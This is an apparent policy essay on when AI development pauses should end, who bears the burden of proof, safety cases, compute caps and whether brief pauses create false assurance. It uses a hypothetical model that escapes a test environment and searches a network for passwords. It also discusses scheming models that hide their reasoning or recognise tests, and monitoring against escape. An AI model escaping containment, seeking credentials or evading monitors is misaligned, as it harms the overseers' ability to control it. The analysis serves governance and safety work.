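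The whole task won't fit into a six-week halt, but a developer could write the conditions beforehand, while still training models. Finke urges AI companies to start from their existing conditions for releasing models, which are necessary conditions, and develop them into sufficient ones. A company that fails a necessary condition can't go ahead, but outsiders would need sufficient conditions to know when it may.

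### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the individual model. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research.
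3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Investigators contain the model, find out why it failed, and put safety measures in place.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

This gives the investigators a specific result to explain. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher bar for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. That would make a lucky pass less likely. Suppose a dangerous model fails a noisy test 80% of the time. If its developer can run the test ten times and report the best result, the model has an 89% chance of passing at least once. If it must pass three independent tests of this kind in the same attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 8%.

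The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who decides when development can restart. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, subject to public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, the developers decide together, which may violate competition law. With a mutual auditor, one outside organisation tests every developer's models, and no developer resumes without its permission. In the legal version, a regulator decides on the auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor for the near term and think the law should eventually require pausing. They admit that companies may not want to give an auditor that much power.

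Their largest gap is that they leave both the danger threshold and the safety threshold to future research, and they expect whoever makes the decision to need discretion. They also see several ways to cheat. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, while one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests, though auditors could make this harder by keeping some tests secret. A developer bound only by contract could continue its work and pay the penalty.

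By the end of 2025 companies had not filled the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think such a policy should name measurable levels of risk, say how well safeguards must work at each level, and commit the company to pausing until the safeguards are good enough. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as a pause, and it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without defining that, a company would struggle to show that its risk has fallen far enough to restart.

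Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company's actual behavior may be better or worse. Their assessment also predates Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge.

### Proof, consensus and consent

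PauseAI, which campaigns for a long halt, sets far stricter conditions. It wants an international agency to approve large training runs. It would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed", and then only under strong democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). The group accepts that guaranteeing safety may be impossible, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems.

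PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes the condition for resuming development in two quite different ways. One is broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and the other is that building "provably safe AI" becomes possible. Experts can agree that a bridge is safe without a mathematical proof, so an agency might reach opposite decisions on the same evidence depending on which condition it applied.

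The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superhuman AI built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists possible conditions for lifting the halt. These include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting the conditions would take perhaps decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

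MIRI has thought harder than most about who would decide whether a pause ends. According to its *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on any fundamental change. A technical body could adjust the limits on training, subject to the council's veto. The halt would therefore continue if the two governments disagreed, which is the reverse of how Finke's agreement would end. Either government could still withdraw, but only with twelve months' notice, during which the other parties could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

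The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public firmly supports it. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement is short and, understandably, doesn't specify who would decide which scientists count and how much public support is enough. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the same question open when it cites a proposal for a moratorium until experts and policymakers are confident that powerful systems are safe. Either group could well become confident before the other.

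Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which AI development would pause when government AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. The same institutes could presumably decide when the risks were acceptable again.

A more modest condition from the 2023 debate would let developers resume once it was clear how to advance by some limited amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, then require them to stop again before going further. The judge would need to know whether a model slightly larger than the last one would be dangerous and whether anyone would notice the warning signs in time, but not how to make superintelligence safe. That is still a lot to ask, and small risks add up. Fifty steps with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each would carry a total risk of nearly 5%, so the risk allowed at each step would have to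 be much smaller than "negligible" suggests.

| Proposal | What somebody must show | Who judges | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | That conditions written during the first five years hold | A new organisation, after states approve the conditions | States may agree to extend by two years; otherwise the limits end |
| Alaga and Schuett | That the model passes a safety threshold | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | The pause continues |
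| One step at a time | That the next advance carries negligible catastrophic risk | Not specified | The pause continues |
| PauseAI | That safety is guaranteed and control is democratic | An international agency | The pause continues, possibly for ever |
| Scher and colleagues | A record of solved alignment problems, consensus and working controls | The United States and China, unanimously | The halt continues |
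| 2025 superintelligence statement | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | The prohibition continues |

### One three-month pause

The conditions that could end a pause fall into six groups: dates, completed repairs, test thresholds, scientific understanding, institutions and consent. To compare them, suppose a company stops reinforcement learning on its newest model on 1 March, after the model broke out of a test environment and searched the company's network for passwords. The company hopes to restart on 1 June.

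If a pause ends on a set date, the company only has to wait, so it has no need to game the condition. It can still use the pause to prepare a larger training run for afterward.

Completing a list of repairs is also an achievable condition. By June, engineers could close the route the model used, replace the exposed passwords and have outsiders try to break in again. The company could cheat mainly when writing the list, by leaving out anything difficult or counting an activity as a result. OpenAI's September condition did the latter when it required further red-teaming without specifying what the red-teaming had to find. The company would find it much harder to trim the list in May if someone else had approved it in March. But completing even a full list of repairs wouldn't explain why the model went after the passwords.

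Whether a company can meet a test threshold depends on how demanding the threshold is. By the rule of three, the company could support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks by June, but not a claim about years of unsupervised operation. The choice of testers matters too. Finke describes a test of safeguards against misuse in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A company using the closed test as its exit criterion would have restarted, but would still be paused if it had used the open test.

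Scientific understanding could be a fairly narrow condition. The company might require its researchers to explain why the model searched for passwords, and to use the explanation to predict what it would do in untested situations. Three months might be enough for that, and wrong predictions would be easy to spot. Researchers won't reach a consensus on how to align superintelligence by June, and they may never be able to prove that a system is safe. The broader the question, the more the answer depends on which experts the company asks.

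Institutions are slow to build. By June the company could hire an auditor and sign a contract giving the auditor a veto, but it couldn't bring about a national regulator, let alone the global project that Scher and colleagues want. The obvious way to game this condition is to create a body without veto power. Even a real regulator would only make a good decision more likely, and wouldn't make the model itself safer.

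A board of directors could consent to a restart quickly, while a legislature could take longer. Pollsters could measure public opinion within days, but the results would depend heavily on the wording of the question, and the company could advertise to sway them. Public consent might also be hard to get, as PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. If the company needed unanimous agreement from rival governments, it would probably never restart, even with a perfectly safe model.

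A sensible condition for ending a halt this short would probably require the repairs, a test designed by outsiders, and the narrow explanation of what went wrong. The explanation is the requirement most likely to delay the restart, and the one a company would be most tempted to reclassify as ongoing research.

### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett gave several reasons in the 2023 debate why a pause might never end. If AI companies must prove their systems safe, and the main fear is of an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination, then nobody is likely to meet that standard in six months, and perhaps not in decades. Other people would find further reasons to keep the ban, such as protecting jobs. Ending the pause would also become more frightening the longer it lasted, because companies could suddenly apply years of improvements in chips and methods. Maintaining it would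 require increasingly intrusive enforcement as training became cheaper, and the world would go without whatever AI could have done for medicine and prosperity.

The argument about sudden jumps depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. PauseAI quotes an estimate by Nora Belrose, another participant in that debate, that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 16 over ten years, but by only 7% over three months. Algorithms improve faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so if algorithmic research continued during the halt, three months would add about another 30%. That is noticeable but far smaller than a decade's backlog, and Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad.

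PauseAI takes the danger of pausing for too long seriously, and proposes to prevent it by stating clearly when development should resume. But a clear condition doesn't help if nothing could satisfy it. When a model fails a condition, the pause is working as intended, however long it lasts, provided that safe models would pass; otherwise, its continuation isn't evidence that the model is unsafe. Anyone proposing a condition could therefore first try to describe the evidence that a safe system would be able to produce. PauseAI could fairly reply that safe superintelligence may be impossible, and that a permanent ban would then be the correct result.

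### Who has to act, and by when

Several devices could guard against both failures, and they work better together than separately.

With automatic extension, a pause continues if nobody acts. In the three-month example, it would continue for another 30 days unless somebody certified by 1 June that the company had met the condition. A company that wanted to restart would therefore need a decision, and silence or an unfinished report wouldn't be enough. Finke's two-year extension isn't automatic, because the parties have to agree to it. Barnett would point out that a judge who preferred the pause could prolong an automatic one by doing nothing.

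A deadline for the judge deals with that. The auditor might have to rule within 14 days of receiving the evidence and publish reasons that name any missing evidence. Missing the deadline must also have a consequence, or the judge can ignore it. Sending the case to a second judge seems better than letting either side win automatically. The MIRI draft has some similar deadlines. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change important thresholds alone, but after 30 days the change needs the council's approval. A state that receives a formal inquiry in a dispute has five days to respond.

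Independent adjudication matters most for conditions that need judgment, such as whether an explanation is convincing, and less for those an engineer can check, such as whether a network route is closed. But an auditor whom the company pays and can replace is only partly independent. If several developers shared the auditor, as Alaga and Schuett propose, no single developer could easily dismiss it.

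A staged restart lowers the stakes of each ruling. The company could first resume at a tenth of the planned scale, with the model cut off from the network, and go further only if the monitors found nothing new after two weeks. A mistake then should do less harm, so the judge could reasonably accept weaker evidence than for the full run. The early stages would also produce evidence that nobody could collect during the pause. But if each stage leads to the next unless somebody objects, the company is still resuming by default, only more slowly.

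Finally, the rules need a way to replace an exit condition that can't be met. After three extensions, for example, the auditor could be required to state whether any realistic evidence would satisfy the condition. If none would, the company could propose a replacement, which the auditor would have to approve to keep the company from weakening the standard.

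## Who should have to prove what before work resumes?

Asking where the burden of proof lies usually means asking three questions: who has to produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and which side prevails if it is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to produce the evidence and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant is acquitted if it falls short. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter applied that standard to proof of safety, so reasonable doubt would have counted against the developer.

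### One test result, two outcomes

The company from the last section stopped a reinforcement learning run on 1 March after its model broke out of a test environment and searched for passwords. Suppose everyone agrees that the retrained model is good enough if it does this in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. The company runs 1,000 independent tasks, and the model does it once. By the usual 5% standard, this result rules out true rates above about 1 in 210 and below about 1 in 19,500. The agreed limit is well inside that range, so the result doesn't show whether the model's true rate is above or below it.

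If the evidence doesn't settle whether the model meets the limit, whether work resumes depends on who has the burden of proof. The work stays stopped if the company has to show that the model meets the limit, but it resumes if the objectors have to show that the model doesn't, even though the evidence and the standard are the same.

About 3,750 more tasks without a failure would satisfy the standard, and the company could probably run those quickly. But many other questions about a model take much longer to answer, and most of them will still be open when a short pause ends. The default determines how those are resolved, so it matters more in a six-week pause than in a ten-year one.

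The right standard of proof depends on how large a loss an unsafe model could cause. In the earlier worked example, making that loss ten times larger raised the confidence the developer needed from 90% to 99%. People who expect different losses will therefore want different standards, even if they agree about who should produce the evidence.

### Why developers might carry the burden

Developers hold most of the information, including the model, its training data and the records of what it did. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to share. If objectors had to produce the evidence for keeping a pause in place, a developer could get work resumed by sharing very little.

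Even outside assessors depend on the developer that invites them. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but they can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

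Developers also create the risk. Sean Heelan, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, complains that OpenAI assumes by default that its training must happen and that it will try to minimise incidents. He would start from the rule that a company may not interfere with other people's systems, and allow training only if the company guarantees that it won't. If that guarantee is hard to give, he thinks that is the company's problem. Mowshowitz is a little more lenient. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not unlimited damage.

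Liability law normally makes a company pay after the harm is done, and the injured party generally has to show that the company was careless. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants to keep that liability and add regulation. But compensation is little use after a catastrophe. A developer that wrongly stays paused in June can restart in July, but it may not be able to undo the harm from restarting too early.

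OpenAI accepts this reasoning for at least one activity, developing AI that improves itself without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. This was a fairly small concession, since OpenAI adds that nobody is doing this today.

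### Why the burden might fall on those who want to stop

Opponents of a moratorium argued in 2023 that because governments don't pause most new technologies, anyone who wants them to pause AI should have to show clearly that the benefits would significantly outweigh the costs. They expected the costs to be high. Safety researchers, they argued, learn mostly by watching how new models fail and correcting them, but during a pause they would have to test their ideas on old ones. The opponents also expected some AI development to move underground or to countries with looser rules.

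This presumption is reasonable when a government forces everyone to stop. It is weaker when a developer has stopped one of its own runs after an incident, because the incident is specific evidence of danger and nobody forced the developer to stop. But the point about learning from new models applies to brief pauses too. If some flaws appear only once training continues, requiring proof about them beforehand will keep the work stopped without producing the proof.

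The burden of proof can also shift during the process. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. Florida has to persuade the court first. If it succeeds, OpenAI would then have to satisfy the third party. In a voluntary pause, a serious incident could also shift the burden to the developer by giving it a problem to address.

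Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that nobody should slow AI lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want the United States to prepare for slowing down, since the trade-off might look very different once AI can do AI research by itself. Most of the losses from delay grow with its length. Holding one training run for six weeks would probably postpone a cure by six weeks at most, but a burden of proof that nobody can meet might postpone it for decades.

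A demanding standard for resuming work also risks losing ground to China, though perhaps less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or research methods would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. This makes a demanding standard easier to justify for a pause of months, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks safety will take many years.

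### How to build a safety case

Developers in other dangerous industries usually meet the burden of proof with a safety case. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe this as a report that argues, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will be used. They note that aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument must be defensible, so its writers should expect challenges.

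The writers begin with one claim about a particular system, used in a particular way for a particular period. They divide it into smaller claims that together imply it, and give evidence for each. Reviewers then look for false assumptions, missing evidence and ways the main claim could be false even if every smaller claim were true.

For the company with the password problem, the main claim might be that four more weeks of training in an isolated cluster have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A short outline might look like this, with invented figures:

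| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has at most a 1 in 10 chance of seriously trying to escape | An explanation of the first break-out that correctly predicted behaviour in new tests; reviewed training tasks | The model recognised the tests, or the new tasks still reward breaking out |
| If it tries, it has at most a 1 in 50 chance of getting out | Attacks on the cluster by strong models, including recent versions of this one | Testers find a new route, or the model becomes much more capable during the run |
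| If it gets out, staff have at most a 1 in 20 chance of failing to stop it in time | Drills with planted attacks and measured response times | The model hides its reasoning, or nobody answers the alert |

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 10,000, if we cautiously assume that every escape that staff fail to stop causes severe harm. The figures for containment and response apply to a model that is already trying to escape, so the company can multiply them without assuming that the failures are independent. But the evidence for those figures must then come from models that try hard to escape, rather than from tests on well-behaved ones.

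Suppose the testers find a new route in late May, and the reviewers raise the chance of getting out to 1 in 10. The total rises to 1 in 2,000, and the case fails, but the company at least knows which part to repair. The 1 in 10 chance of an attempt would be much harder to defend, since nobody has a good way to measure it.

Apollo is assessing similar claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo's findings differ from OpenAI's, reviewers can compare the two accounts instead of relying on one.

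### What OpenAI and Amodei would require

OpenAI's September guidelines describe what it thinks developers should document before a frontier RL run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only RL, so they don't apply to internal use or release. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, use versions of the model in training to attack their own isolated environments, and store records where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set the rates at which a run is blocked.

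The approval rules bear more directly on the burden of proof. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, staff have to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

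The developer produces the evidence, and one unconvinced leader can keep the work stopped. The guidelines don't seem to state an acceptable level of risk, though, so each leader applies their own. The vetoes may also protect less than they appear to. If three leaders each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a bad case, they would stop it 66% of the time, but leaders who share the same optimism might do little better than one. Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

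Under the principles for legislation that Amodei published in November, companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also have to test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

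His wording leaves unclear whether a company could proceed by default. In one passage that Lifland quotes, the government could block models "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public", which suggests that an agency would have to establish the risk and that the company could proceed if a test was inconclusive. Another passage describes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", so the company would presumably have to show the improvements. Lawmakers would need to specify who has the burden of proof, since early tests will often be inconclusive.

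### Can anyone make a strong enough case?

Some researchers doubt that companies could write convincing safety cases for much more capable AI, at least in a hurry. One detailed version of this argument assumes that within four years companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. It sets the acceptable chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something similarly permanent) at 0.25% over a company's lifetime. On those assumptions, it puts companies' chance of producing an adequate case below 20%.

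Much of the difficulty is in ruling out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. Evidence about as favourable as anyone could hope for would include a reassuring model design, good results from experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and good behaviour by the model itself. On this argument, the chance of getting such evidence is around 15%, and even then there would be about a 3% chance that the model is scheming.

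Lowering the probability that the model is scheming from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13:1, meaning evidence 13 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is scheming. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, 3% is odds of 3 to 97 and 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399. The first is 12.3 times the second, so 13:1 is slightly more than needed.

A test that safe models passed 95% of the time would provide that ratio only if at most about 7% of scheming models passed it. A rate that low would be hard to achieve when models can often recognise that they are being tested.

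A developer could instead argue that isolation and monitoring would stop a scheming model from doing much harm. By one estimate, there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not reduce the risk even tenfold and stay competitive, and a 25% chance that it could not manage a fourfold reduction. Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety work, optimistically adding the equivalent of six years of research, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own.

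These are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With an acceptable risk of 1%, the remaining evidence would need a ratio of only about 3:1. At 5%, a developer that had reached 3% would need no further evidence about scheming, although it would still have to address model theft and misuse by insiders. The calculation also assumes a scheming model will cause a catastrophe unless something stops it, so it is a poor guide to whether a company could justify training a weaker model for four more weeks in an isolated cluster.

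Its point about behaviour applies more widely. A company that couldn't make the case would have to stay paused for many years, and would probably fall behind the frontier unless its rivals stopped too. Few companies would do that voluntarily, and a relatively careful one might reasonably think it could reduce the total risk more by continuing. If so, researchers may waste their time on tests that would support a safety case if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's plans otherwise. They could do more good by looking for evidence of danger clear enough to persuade outsiders.

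### Limiting computing power instead

The AI Futures Project thinks less highly of safety cases than it used to. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) described an ideal system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government enforces a maximum. If assessors did this well, development would slow most when it was most dangerous. A company caught with a misaligned model would have a reason to withdraw it, whereas a fixed limit on research computing would only make the company train the next one more slowly.

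The August proposal also set out what could go wrong. Risk estimates are subjective, so the system needs competent assessors whom the government listens to. Companies would press the assessors to find that the risks were low, and it is hard to build an institution that resists that pressure. A government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to every frontier company equally.

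Its example of an acceptable risk is a roughly 1% chance per month that each company causes an existential catastrophe. At that rate, three companies would together have about a 42% chance of causing one over 18 months. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project chose 1% because it thought the United States might not manage much better while staying ahead of China. This suggests that a feasible standard could be far from one most people would call safe.

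By December the group had turned against relying on safety cases for now. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's plan for blocking models, and he cites the group's recent post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He still wants the government to have the power to block training. He expects contested judgement calls because risk assessment is immature, but he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

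In one version of the caps from August, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would only have to check how the computing power was used, so nobody would have to prove that a model was safe or dangerous.

This is an advantage while the tests are poor, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to restart a particular run. A company could stay under the cap and still put the model that searched for passwords back into training the next day. Caps could slow the whole industry, and safety cases, however rough, could govern individual restarts.

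### Does a strict burden make every pause long?

A developer that has to prove its case won't necessarily stay paused for long. Suppose it presents its evidence every six weeks and restarts when the evidence is good enough. If it has an 80% chance of succeeding each time, the pause lasts seven and a half weeks on average. At 30% the average is 20 weeks, and at 10% 60 weeks.

The developer's chance of meeting the burden of proof during a brief pause depends mostly on how broad a claim it has to prove. It may well be able to show within six weeks that it has closed an escape route. The one-step-at-a-time condition from the 2023 debate is much broader. *We're not ready*, the essay that proposed it, found it plausible that the right time to spend paused, or alternating pauses with small advances, could be decades or more. Anyone who wants both a strict burden of proof and a brief pause therefore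 has to accept a fairly narrow claim.

### Intermediate standards

A standard weaker than proof of safety might require a developer to show only that its model is no worse than something else.

A company could be judged against its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI already have rules of this kind, which reflect a sensible concern that stopping achieves less if others carry on. But every company can pass such a test while the total risk stays high. If five companies each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk would be 4.9%. If one stopped, it would still be 3.9%, so each could truthfully claim to add only a little. Comparing each company with its most careful rival would at least raise the standard.

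A comparison with the developer's previous model is easier, because staff can give both models the same tests and some of the tests' faults will affect both results equally. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a comparison like this. However, nobody has proved the previous model safe either, and a more capable model can do more harm with the same flaws. Small declines also accumulate. If each model were 10% worse than the last, a difference that tests might easily miss, the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as bad as the original.

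InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the models. This is easier than proving a model safe, and a company could test much of its monitoring in a few weeks with planted attacks.

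The levels would be harder to define. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify how the limits would be enforced.

Another possibility is to divide the burden. The company would have to prove the claims it can realistically test, for example that the repairs work, the model has stopped searching for passwords, and monitors catch planted attacks. If any of these results were inconclusive, the run would stay stopped. Once an independent auditor had accepted the claims, anyone who still objected would have to identify a specific danger, and the company would have to answer it.

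Under this rule, the single failure in 1,000 tasks would keep the company paused on 1 June until it had done more testing, but a general worry that the model might be scheming would not. If the model were scheming and had left no evidence, training could still resume, with only the isolation and monitoring to limit the damage.

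## Does a brief pause create false assurance?

A pause creates false assurance if it leaves people more confident in a model, or in its developer, than the evidence warrants, and they act on that confidence. They might give the model access to sensitive records, buy the company's shares or stop asking for regulation.

In the weak test described earlier, a pass raised the probability that a model was safe only from 80% to 81%. Suppose a hospital will let a model handle patient records only if it is at least 90% sure that the model is safe. If news of a restart raises its confidence to 95%, it hands over the records because of a test that provided almost no evidence. If the news raises its confidence to 85%, the hospital is overconfident but still withholds the records. And if its confidence had started at 40%, lower than the evidence justified, a rise to 60% would reassure it without making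 it overconfident. A poll showing that trust rose after a pause therefore wouldn't settle whether the pause had created false assurance.

Anthropic's delay is slightly odd because the next model doesn't exist yet. Six weeks of security work might reasonably make people a little more hopeful about that model, but the delay is no evidence about the models Anthropic already sells. These include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out three weeks before the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

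### Honest pauses can mislead too

Much of the argument about pauses has been about motives. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, found that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it marketing for the share sale to saying it didn't go nearly far enough. He thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and that people can find flaws in the message without rejecting it. Whether a company misleads people depends on what they hear and whether they believe it, so even a sincere company can mislead people who hear a stronger claim than it made.

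The press coverage of 30 November implied more than Amodei had claimed. He wrote that the delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve its security and alignment. The Associated Press report carried by WPXI opens by saying Anthropic was delaying training "to make sure it meets safety standards", which suggests that somebody will have checked the model against a standard by January. Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a release, but Anthropic had postponed the start of training. Someone who read only the headline could easily picture a finished model waiting for inspection. Both articles describe the delay more accurately further down, and neither is evidence of what readers came to believe.

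A company can also be too reassuring without saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from August, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

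Publicity can be a poor guide to how much a company has held back. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote about the cost only in October, in a defensive post. The six-week delay, by contrast, came with a legislative programme and a day of headlines. If public confidence follows the headlines, it may depend little on the length of the delay, let alone on what the company learned.

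### Could anyone tell whether the delay was real?

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's training schedule, so some readers wondered whether the company had delayed anything. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training.

There is fairly good evidence against this. The October prospectus disclosed a delay, and Tech Trenches, an unfriendly source, believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed to what a company gives up when it moves researchers from capabilities to safety work. Nolan reports that the dozens who have already moved will stay in their new roles indefinitely. A company gives up less by moving pretraining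 staff during a natural gap between runs, so the transfers don't rule out such a gap. But a company that expected to need those staff back in January would be unlikely to move them indefinitely.

Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing. That seems plausible, since many employees presumably know when the run was meant to start. But if the delay is genuine and Anthropic sets a low bar for itself in January, staff may have no lie to expose.

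These arguments make it more likely that the delay is sincere, but they don't show that the next model will be safe. A reader who concludes from the delay's sincerity that the model is safe has been falsely reassured, even if everyone at Anthropic was honest.

### What the share price can't show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Too much else was going on to conclude that the delay reassured investors.

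MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen by roughly 11% on the Friday, and by more than 3% again before Monday's open. Nolan adds that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, though the company hadn't confirmed it and some experts doubted it. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

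The index change may not explain the rise either. Joining an index usually brings buyers, but SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

Tech Trenches concedes that nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay, yet concludes that the market didn't treat six weeks as a cost. That doesn't follow. If index buying had raised the price by 18% and the delay had lowered it by 2%, the shares would still have closed up about 16%, as they did. Even without the other news, a jump would have been hard to interpret. Investors might have thought the next model would be safer, or that the rules Amodei proposed would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

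### Privacy seals and paid auditors

No published survey seems to have measured how the pauses of 2026 affected trust in AI companies, but an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group no news, a second group an ordinary article about a pause, and a third group the same article with a sentence explaining that the company judges its own readiness. They would ask everyone how safe they think the company's models are and whether they want stricter laws. If the second group was more trusting than the first, and the added sentence removed most of that difference, the article probably led people to assume an independent check. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups.

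The closest measurements come from other fields. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites carrying the best-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, and sites with something to hide had more reason to want the seal. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

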